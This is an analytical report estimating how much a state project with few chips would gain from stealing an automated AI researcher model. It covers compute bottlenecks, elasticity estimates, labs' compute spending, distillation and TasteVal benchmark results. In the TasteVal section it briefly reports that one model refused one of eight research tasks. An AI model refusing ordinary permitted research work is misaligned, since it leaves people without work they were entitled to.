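**Small experiments.** A lab may be able to test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones. This helps a chip-poor project more than a rich one. Suppose a useful trial takes 50,000 B300e for a month. The small Chinese project, with 25,000 B300e for experiments, would wait two months for each result, so ten trials that each build on the last would take 20 months. A leading American lab could run them in ten months on a small part of its chips. If trials a hundredth of that size are nearly as informative, the small project could get each result as quickly as the American lab, though the American lab could still run many more trials at once.

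**Better choice of experiments.** Copies could think harder about which experiments to run, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, reports that one model got more out of its experiment compute when it spent more tokens thinking. If both sides run the same model, each gets more from its experiments by about the same factor, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The original lab may do somewhat better, because it still has its records of past experiments.

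**Efficiency gains.** When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same chips. K in the formula can therefore grow even if the number of chips stays fixed. There may be a lot of room for such gains. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by six to sixteen orders of magnitude after AI systems take over AI research. Efficiency gains multiply the number of experiments that rich and poor projects alike can run. The richer project would probably find new methods first, but a poorer one could copy methods, unlike chips, once they became public.

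Davidson adds that a lab needs only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck. For instance, it might improve the software that lets a model use tools, which takes few large experiments. A project with few chips would gain most from such a route, if one exists.

Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software) will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects a bottleneck, if there is one, to matter mainly in the later stages, after the amount of thinking has grown by several factors of ten. At r = −0.2, a hundred times as much thinking gives 60 per cent of the pace it would at r = 0, while 100,000 times as much gives only about 6 per cent.

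Davidson's estimate is about whether software alone can produce such a jump anywhere. For a project with a tenth of the leader's chips, the chance of doing it in a year would be lower. Tadepalli's simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of cases, but that figure is not comparable with Davidson's because the model leaves out experiment compute and uses a different definition of an explosion.

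### Epoch AI's case for strong complementarity

Davidson was answering Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research needs both thought and data from experiments. They note that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each growing three- to fourfold a year. This pattern would appear if progress depended on experiments, but also if increased funding for AI had paid for more chips and more researchers at the same time. Erdil and Barnett accept that the pattern cannot show how strongly thought and experimental data complement each other.

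They take their estimate from American manufacturing, where a 2014 study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. They add that programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades, with better libraries and recently with AI tools, and that no explosion of progress followed. They conclude that people should, by default, treat an explosion driven by software alone as unlikely.

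The manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research, because an AI lab can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size and a factory cannot test a new washing machine that way. But weak links do seem common. Jones and Tonetti model automation across the whole economy with an elasticity between tasks of less than one. In their model, the resulting acceleration raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040, because people still do some of the tasks, and do so slowly.

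Strong complementarity would slow projects with many chips and projects with few, and under constant returns the ratio of their paces would stay the same. But it would make the theft much less valuable. The table compares the middle Chinese project with the original American lab. A pace of 1 is the American lab's pace today, assuming it has 3,000 human researchers. The table uses the earlier estimate that the project's copies would do 11,000 to 110,000 days of useful human work each day, and assumes that both sides use half their chips for experiments once they have the model.

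| | r = 0 | r = −0.2 | r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle project with 3,000 people, no stolen model and all its chips on experiments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle project with the stolen model | 0.7–2.2 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Original lab with the same model | 5–17 | 4–8 | 3–4 |

At r = −0.4, the project would gain almost nothing from the stolen model and might lose by giving half its chips to copies, though it could avoid that loss by running fewer. At r = 0, the theft could make its research more than four times as fast. These figures depend on guesses about how much of the copies' work is useful, and they treat a day of a copy's work as equal to a day of a person's. A model much better than any human researcher would do more for both sides.

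The need for experiments could also prevent an explosion, even without a hard ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) define the "returns to research" as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the returns are above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and progress accelerates. Their estimates range from below 1 to well above it. But with a Cobb-Douglas function, if experiment compute has a weight of two thirds and does not grow, only a third of each proportional increase in thinking carries through to research effort. That divides the returns by three and puts all their central estimates below 1.

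Davidson's point about efficiency gains is a direct reply to this calculation. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, experiment compute in effect grows, and there is no reason to divide by three. The disagreement is partly about whether experiments on models of a fixed ability stay useful as the best models improve. If they don't, reducing the compute needed for small experiments won't help much, and a lab's progress will depend on how fast it gets chips. That would favour the United States, where the chip supply is growing faster than in China.

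### Whether the formula can stretch so far

According to Forethought, the studies behind the economists' estimates typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. A stolen model could multiply the amount of thinking a hundredfold or more. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists use it partly because it is mathematically convenient.

The history of AI gives one reason to doubt that compute or labour can become a hard bottleneck. A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a copy of Davidson's note on a discussion forum, points out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the present boom, while the human labour devoted to leading AI research grew by only three or four.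 If either input could become a hard bottleneck, such uneven growth should have made one of them nearly worthless.

When applied to 2012, the formula gives a result that is hard to believe at r = −0.4. With today's inputs set to 1, experiment compute in 2012 was 10<sup>−8</sup> and thinking was about 10<sup>−3.5</sup>, so doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1 per cent. At r = −0.2 the figure is about 8 per cent, which is still low but easier to believe. The commenter also notes that, with complements, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, which AI companies have not done. The same logic implies that the share of chips used for copies falls when each copy needs less compute to run.

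Another reader replied that the price of compute relative to wages had also fallen by many orders of magnitude, so the mix of inputs would have changed even if they were poor substitutes. Measuring r requires comparing the change in quantities with the change in prices. Davidson still found the original objection convincing against the simple formula and took it as further evidence that r is above −0.2.

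Davidson thought a different version of the formula was more defensible. It replaces experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, each using 1 per cent as much compute as the lab's largest training run. That number equals 100 times the lab's total compute divided by the compute of its largest run. It has not grown by many factors of ten, because training runs have grown as well, and Davidson guesses that it has fallen. He sees this as a problem for the new version too, since progress has not slowed. The choice of version matters a great deal because Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted both to data from AI labs and got conflicting answers.

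In the near-frontier version, how much a shortage of chips limits a thief's research depends on the size of the model it wants to build. Suppose the original lab's total compute is ten times that of its largest training run, which is enough for 1,000 near-frontier experiments. A project with a tenth of the chips could run only 100 experiments of the same size. If it planned a successor a tenth as large, it could shrink its experiments in proportion and run 1,000. It could then learn as much about small models as the lab learned about large ones, but its successor would be trained with much less compute.

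Time also limits experiments. Some take weeks no matter how many chips are available, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes. This limit helps the chip-poor project relative to a richer one, because it stops the richer project from using all its extra chips to progress faster.

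### Ideas that work only at large scale

The formula treats all improvements alike, but some may help only when a lab has enough compute to use them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes this as a key crux, because software alone is less likely to set off an intelligence explosion if the most important advances need a lot of compute to be useful. Of all these arguments, this one implies the largest gap between projects with a lot of compute and projects with little.

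Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithmic progress improved the efficiency of the main stage of training about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If both rates lasted for three years, the large models would gain almost 16-fold and the small ones 3.4-fold. A project that could train only small models would miss most of the benefit even if it knew every method.

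They also give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so capability can never exceed T<sup>2</sup>. A project with a tenth of the training compute would have a ceiling a hundredth as high, whatever its copies discovered. The stolen model would work as well as before, because running it requires no retraining, but the project might be unable to train a better one.

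The pattern may partly reflect what labs chose to look for. Companies that expected ever larger training runs had little reason to seek methods that work best on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a lasting shortage of compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A Chinese project could have its copies search for such algorithms from the start and test them on the chips it had.

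## What the records of AI labs show

The choices labs make could in principle settle the disagreement about r. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that can easily replace thinking with experiments should buy far more compute per researcher, while a lab that needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu, of MIT and Yale, used this idea to estimate the elasticity of substitution at leading AI labs. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

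For each observation they collected or estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. They assume that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants to do. With the constant-elasticity formula, that assumption leads to

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is pay, p is the price of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a lab would keep the same amount of compute per employee at σ = 0, have ten times as much at σ = 1, and have a hundred times as much at σ = 2. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ as the slope of a line fitted to the observations, allowing for lasting differences between labs.

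The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. It corresponds to an r of about 0.6. If thinking and experiments are weighted equally, a lab with a hundred times as much thinking and the same experiment compute would work about 35 times as fast, and more thinking would keep raising its pace without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of research compute. A lab can run fewer of these as its models grow, because each experiment has to grow too. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments.

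A made-up example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was while pay stays the same, and a lab responds by using a hundred times as much compute per employee. A tenfold change in relative prices has led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to staff, so σ is 2. Suppose also that the lab's models take a hundred times as much compute to train as before. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, and the lab runs as many per employee as it did before. If σ is measured using these experiments instead of raw compute, it is 0, because the price rose tenfold and the ratio of experiments to staff didn't change.

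Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

The choice also affects Davidson's argument that better software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. In the near-frontier version, the number of experiments stays the same while the lab keeps training bigger models, because better software increases the effective compute for experiments and for the final model by the same factor.

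On the same assumptions as before, the two estimates imply very different gains from stealing the model. At σ = 2.58, the middle Chinese project, with 240,000 B300e and no stolen model, would work at 0.6 times the present pace of an American lab with 3,000 human researchers. The stolen model would raise this to 1.4 to 12 times the American lab's present pace. At σ = 0, the project would work at 0.27 times that pace with or without the model, because the shortage of experiments would be its only constraint.

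### How far to trust the estimates

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed it was a third of their estimate of training compute for every lab in every year. They took the fraction from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the near-frontier version, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption keeps the number of experiments constant for the whole decade. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio changed a lot. The same training figures are also on both sides of the near-frontier version's equation, which makes its apparent success in explaining 98 per cent of the variation in the data less impressive.

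If the ratio differed from one third but stayed fixed, the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But there is some reason to think the ratio changes. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. When a lab's total compute keeps growing but its largest training run does not, the lab can run more near-frontier experiments. GPT-5 came out in 2025, just after the data end, but similar, smaller shifts could have happened earlier.

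Whitfill and Wu's finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also less stable than they suggest when they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. When they calculate the price of compute differently, the first version gives an elasticity of 0.89, which would make the two complements. That corresponds to an r of −0.12, inside the range Davidson finds most likely. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with either substitutes or complements.

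The near-frontier version gives an elasticity near or below zero in every check, but every check makes the same assumption about research compute. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard error to about 0.42, so the true elasticity could be as high as 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett rely on. Even if the assumption holds, this version does not show that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

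Other parts of the data are rough too. The staff counts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu took the pay figures for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 from company accounts, and filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also treat all labour alike, so their estimates cannot show what would happen if researchers became cleverer or thought faster.

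Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They say it remains unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow, the point on which the two versions differ. They think the ideal evidence would come from labs that gave their teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and then compared the teams' progress. Researchers cannot separate cause from effect using past records, because a lab with a promising idea may hire people and rent chips for it at the same time. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

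Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. They also suggest a still cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the amount of thinking is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights, it raises the pace of research by 41 per cent at r = 0 and by 38 per cent at r = −0.4, and a manager could hardly guess accurately enough to tell these apart. A hundredfold increase raises the pace tenfold in the first case and about fourfold in the second, a difference that a trial might detect. A lab can practically make a change of that size with AI labour, since it can start a hundred times as many copies but cannot hire a hundred times as many people.

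### Where labs' compute has gone

Spending records show how much compute AI labs have devoted to experiments. The most detailed figures are for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $7 billion on compute. Epoch AI estimates that $5 billion of this went to research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion to inference. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million. The rest of the R&D budget paid for experiments, basic research, artificial training data and other development work.

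These numbers come from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. If research actually cost $1 billion that year, the final runs' share of R&D compute would be 12 per cent instead of about 10.

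Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately for each released model. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

Whitfill and Wu's one-to-three ratio of research to training is based on the same press figures. Since the final runs cost about $500 million, most of the $3 billion for "training" must have gone to something else, presumably much of it to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of R&D as on final runs.

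Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Both had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took about 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. These percentages would probably be higher if Denain and Wu could count operations instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

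The table shows how labs divided their compute spending between R&D and inference. The figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI, which took Anthropic's from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
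| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from Where's Your Ed At, lists OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under "research and development" and "cost of revenue", which are counted in the table as R&D compute and inference. The payments total $16.6 billion, close to the $16 billion that Epoch AI used as OpenAI's cloud spending for the year. But Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split about evenly between R&D and inference. The accounts may classify some work differently, so a share between a half and two thirds seems reasonable.

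Labs are spending more on compute in 2026, but the figures don't show how they divide it among uses. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's spending for the first half of the year, which was nearly four times its spending in the first half of 2025. R&D totals are also becoming harder to interpret, because when a lab's own models write its research code, the cost of running them can count as research compute. An R&D budget can therefore grow without the lab running more experiments.

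### What the budgets mean for a thief

The final training run, which produces a model's weights, accounts for a small part of what the lab spent on R&D. Someone who steals the weights also benefits from the experiments that shaped the model, but would need new experiments to build a successor. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. An engineer can read the model's design from the weights and the software that runs them, but the methods for producing its training data are much harder to recover.

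MiniMax and Z.ai both spent more on R&D compute than on staff. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff. In the first nine months of the year, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff. Copies of a stolen AI researcher would replace some of the staff's work but would need more compute, which is already the larger cost. Z.ai spent so little on inference that it would have to take almost all the chips for running copies from its existing research.

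However, a few hundred thousand chips were enough for important research as recently as 2024. That year OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. The small Chinese project, with 126,000 H100e, would have slightly more than OpenAI had at the start of 2024, and the middle project, with 600,000, would have considerably more than OpenAI had at the end of it.

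Whether a project could repeat such a year depends on the size of the experiments it needs. An automated researcher would probably be much larger than the models of 2024, so testing ideas near its scale would take many more chips. The middle project would have enough chips if small experiments were informative enough, but if it needed near-frontier ones, its chips would support far fewer experiments than OpenAI's did.

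### How far labs with few chips trail

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lab that did well with little compute. Its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and gives a speculative figure of ten times that for o1. DeepSeek also introduced methods that other labs adopted. Multi-head latent attention compresses the intermediate results that a model stores for long texts. GRPO reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question.

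Chinese labs have stayed fairly close behind. Dan Wang estimates the gap at six to nine months. Epoch AI finds that the gap on its combined index of benchmarks has not widened much, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has suggested that the overall gap may be widening.

A lag of six to nine months is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a Chinese lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute has about what OpenAI had 20 months earlier, and it would trail by about 20 months if progress depended only on a lab's own chips. If Wang's estimate is right, something else makes up 11 to 14 of those months. The possible explanations are greater efficiency, rented chips and distillation.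 This comparison shows only roughly how much they have to account for, because it assumes that the labs' methods are equally good and the benchmarks are fair.

### Efficiency and copying

DeepSeek's record fits Epoch AI's suggestion that a lab with little compute may take risks on unusual methods that could save a lot of it, while a leading lab has more to lose if a huge training run fails.

But Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to find new methods faster, because they can test more ideas and test them at the scale where they will use them. These labs also pay more. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. The modern language model, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

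The labs with the most chips also had the most money and many of the best researchers, so any of the three could explain their success. Epoch AI concedes that some of the discoveries may not have needed much compute. The effect of chips would be easier to isolate if someone stole an automated researcher, because the thief and the lab would have researchers of the same quality and only their chips would differ.

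A lab with few chips can also copy another lab's work. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months from only an outline of DeepMind's method. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. It scored about 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

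Copying takes time, though. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on other R&D than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not let them skip the experiments. The leading labs can also copy, especially when Chinese labs publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

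### Rented chips

Chinese labs may keep up partly because they have more compute than a count of the chips in China suggests. Pilz and Khan's ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 11:1 to 8.1:1 when they count compute by who uses it instead of where it is. That difference equals two to three months of growth at OpenAI's rate.

However, rented chips cannot explain the results of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute and Z.ai rents most of it, so their published spending already includes rented chips, wherever those chips are, and the tenfold gap with Anthropic remains. The comparison uses the accounts of only these two companies, so DeepSeek or Moonshot could be different.

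If chips rented abroad contributed much to Chinese labs' past performance, that performance overstates what the labs could do with the chips in China. A state project would probably keep the stolen weights off foreign servers, and the American rule of November 2026 is likely to reduce the supply of rented chips for other work.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a lab with few chips benefit from the compute another lab used to build its model. The lab with few chips sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that would be about 130 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's ability to smaller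 models.

Those smaller models show what distillation can and cannot transfer. AIME and MATH contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
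| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH scores hardly fall until the model becomes very small, but scores on harder tests fall much sooner, so the estimated benefit depends on the test. Epoch AI also looked for cases with a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used some distillation, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. People who compared GPT-5 with its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, preferred GPT-5 only 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5-mini does clearly worse on some benchmarks.

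Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. A threefold saving would equal nearly ten months of growth at OpenAI's rate, which would explain most of the 11 to 14 months that Chinese labs seem to make up. This probably overstates the effect, because distillation saves compute mainly in training a model and much less in the experiments around it.

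DeepSeek researchers have estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if American labs cut off distillation. If the gap is now six months, losing distillation would add only three. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of copying, so the lab has some reason to play down how much it depends on distillation, but its researchers also know better than outsiders what their training data contain.

For these reasons, the short lag is weak evidence that Chinese labs can do original research with few chips. The lag is short partly because of access to American models, and nobody outside the labs knows how much that access shortens it.

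Stealing the weights would make distillation much more effective. A customer sees only the text a model produces, and the lab can block the account. Whoever holds the weights can produce as much text as their chips allow and can also see the probability the model gives every possible next token. Distillation originally meant training on these probabilities. A state project could use them and the text to train smaller copies that need less computing power. The scores in the table suggest that the copies' performance would drop more on hard problems than on easier ones. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

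Distilling the stolen model would not give the project the original lab's later progress. The project would need access to the lab's new models for that, and the lab could keep its best ones for its own use. Epoch AI also points out that reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The project would have to run this training on its own chips.

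### From human staff to copies

All these records describe labs in which people do most of the thinking. Once copies of AI researchers do it instead, thinking needs chips too, and Chinese labs lose much of the advantage their skilled staff now give them. Epoch AI similarly argues that leading labs could run more AI researchers than their rivals, and so pull ahead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

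Delays would also set a follower back further. If copies made the original lab's research four times as fast, the lab would make a year of progress, at today's pace, in the three months a follower needs to train a new model. Even a follower that learned of every new method immediately would then find it much harder to stay close than DeepSeek has.

The thief would have one advantage over DeepSeek, which has had to compete with richer companies for talented people. A stolen model would remove that disadvantage on the first day.

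The statistical estimates are the hardest to apply to AI copies, because copies change the prices the estimates depend on. If an H100 costs about $2 an hour, a B300e costs about $5. If a B300e runs ten copies, each costs roughly $4,400 a year, compared with about $350,000 for a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if a copy were as good as that researcher, its price would be about 80 times lower, a far larger change than any in researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A lab facing the new price should cut its experiment compute per researcher by a factor of about 80,000 if σ = 2.58, but not at all if σ = 0.

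## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

A Chinese project with few chips would gain a lot if its copies got more out of each experiment than people do. A researcher who reaches the same result with half the trial runs effectively has twice the compute for experiments. Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is part of what AI researchers call research taste. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn built *TasteVal*, an October 2026 benchmark, to compare AI systems with human experts on this skill.

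### Measuring research taste

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, including selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models cannot learn the answers, but they describe one they did not use. In that task, an AI system gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select the 500 million that would best train a model with 33.5 million parameters. Kimi K2.6 has about 30,000 times as many parameters.

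The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs, so a model doesn't score higher for being a better programmer. Other AI systems check the messages between the two, rejecting instructions that are too vague and sending back reports in which the coding agent offers research advice. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours and runs one experiment at a time.

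Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then had the same coding agent and 40 hours as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

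To measure efficiency, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever did worse, the expert or the model, and find when the other first reached it. If the expert needed all 40 hours for a score that the model reached in 20, the model is twice as efficient. They average this ratio over six attempts at each task and then over the tasks. They compare the newest models with the expert indirectly, through Claude Opus 5.0, because a direct comparison would ignore anything a model achieved beyond the expert's best score.

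The table shows selected results. The last column gives final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute efficiency | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
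| GLM 5.3 (Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because results vary so much between tasks. It also refused to do one of the eight tasks. Its advantage over a typical expert is probably larger than 2.3, because the human standard is the best of about three attempts at each task, while the model's figure is the average of all its attempts.

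Both Chinese models in the test were less efficient than the best experts, so a Chinese lab would do better to let good researchers choose its experiments. Opus 5.5 was about four times as efficient as GLM 5.3, but stealing a model like Opus 5.5 would make a lab's experiments only about 2.3 times as productive as they would be with skilled staff choosing them.

Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Growth in final scores has not sped up in this way, and they double every 14.6 months. When an expert's score has almost stopped rising, a model that does slightly better can pass it many hours earlier, so a small gain in quality can look like a large saving of compute. On these tasks, the best models mostly reach the experts' results sooner and then go a little further.

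### Thinking in place of experiments

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each experiment and the results of those before it. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of it around October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than compute efficiency, which suggests that even a very good AI researcher will need to run many experiments for some years.

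More thinking does seem to help with choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write up to 200,000 tokens between experiments, it planned more carefully, predicted results and set conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute efficiency rose by 38 per cent, although the interval includes no gain, and the total cost of an attempt rose by 53 per cent.

The 40-hour limit leaves out the chips needed to run the AI models, which a thief would have to supply. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for an H100, experiments account for at most $100 of that, and the rest paid for running AI models, including the coding agent. For experiments this small, running the models can therefore use up much of the compute that better choices save. But a run on 1,000 H100s for ten days would cost $600,000 at the same rate, so a project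 could spend thousands of dollars on running models to plan it and still save far more than that through better choices.

The human attempts cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times as much as the models' attempts. Most of that was salaries, which would matter less to a state project short of chips than they do to a company.

### What a 2.3-fold gain offsets

If a project has a tenth of an American lab's experiment compute and a model that makes each experiment 2.3 times as productive, it can do as much as a lab with 23 per cent of the American lab's compute whose experts choose the experiments themselves. To make up for the whole gap in compute, the model would have to make each experiment ten times as productive. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, models would reach that level about six months after Opus 5.5.

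But the American lab can use the model too, which puts the project back at 10 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for the three Chinese projects, comparing each with a leading American lab. The calculation assumes that both sides use the same share of their chips for experiments and have equally good human researchers.

| Project | Only the project has the model | Both have it | Only the lab has it | Both have it, but the lab's version has doubled in efficiency |
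|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the lab's chips | 23% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Small | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Middle | 31% | 13% | 6% | 7% |
| Large | 81% | 35% | 15% | 18% |

The theft would still help the project a good deal. Without the model, the project's effective experiment compute would fall to 4 per cent of the lab's as soon as the lab started using the model. With it, the project would stay at 10 per cent, at least for a while. The last column shows the case where the lab trains a successor twice as efficient while the project still uses the stolen version. At the recent rate, that doubling would take three months.

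Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI could speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone made progress keep accelerating rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that untested kinds of taste improve as quickly. If progress did accelerate this way, a gap of a few months between the lab and the thief would matter far more than it does now.

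These calculations treat the efficiency gain as extra chips, which is only roughly right. *TasteVal* gave each researcher one chip and measured time, so a figure of 2.3 means finishing in 43 per cent of the time on the same hardware. A second chip would allow two experiments at once, but the researcher would still wait for both to finish before learning from them. When each experiment depends on the last, a project short of chips could therefore stay closer to its rival than the table suggests.

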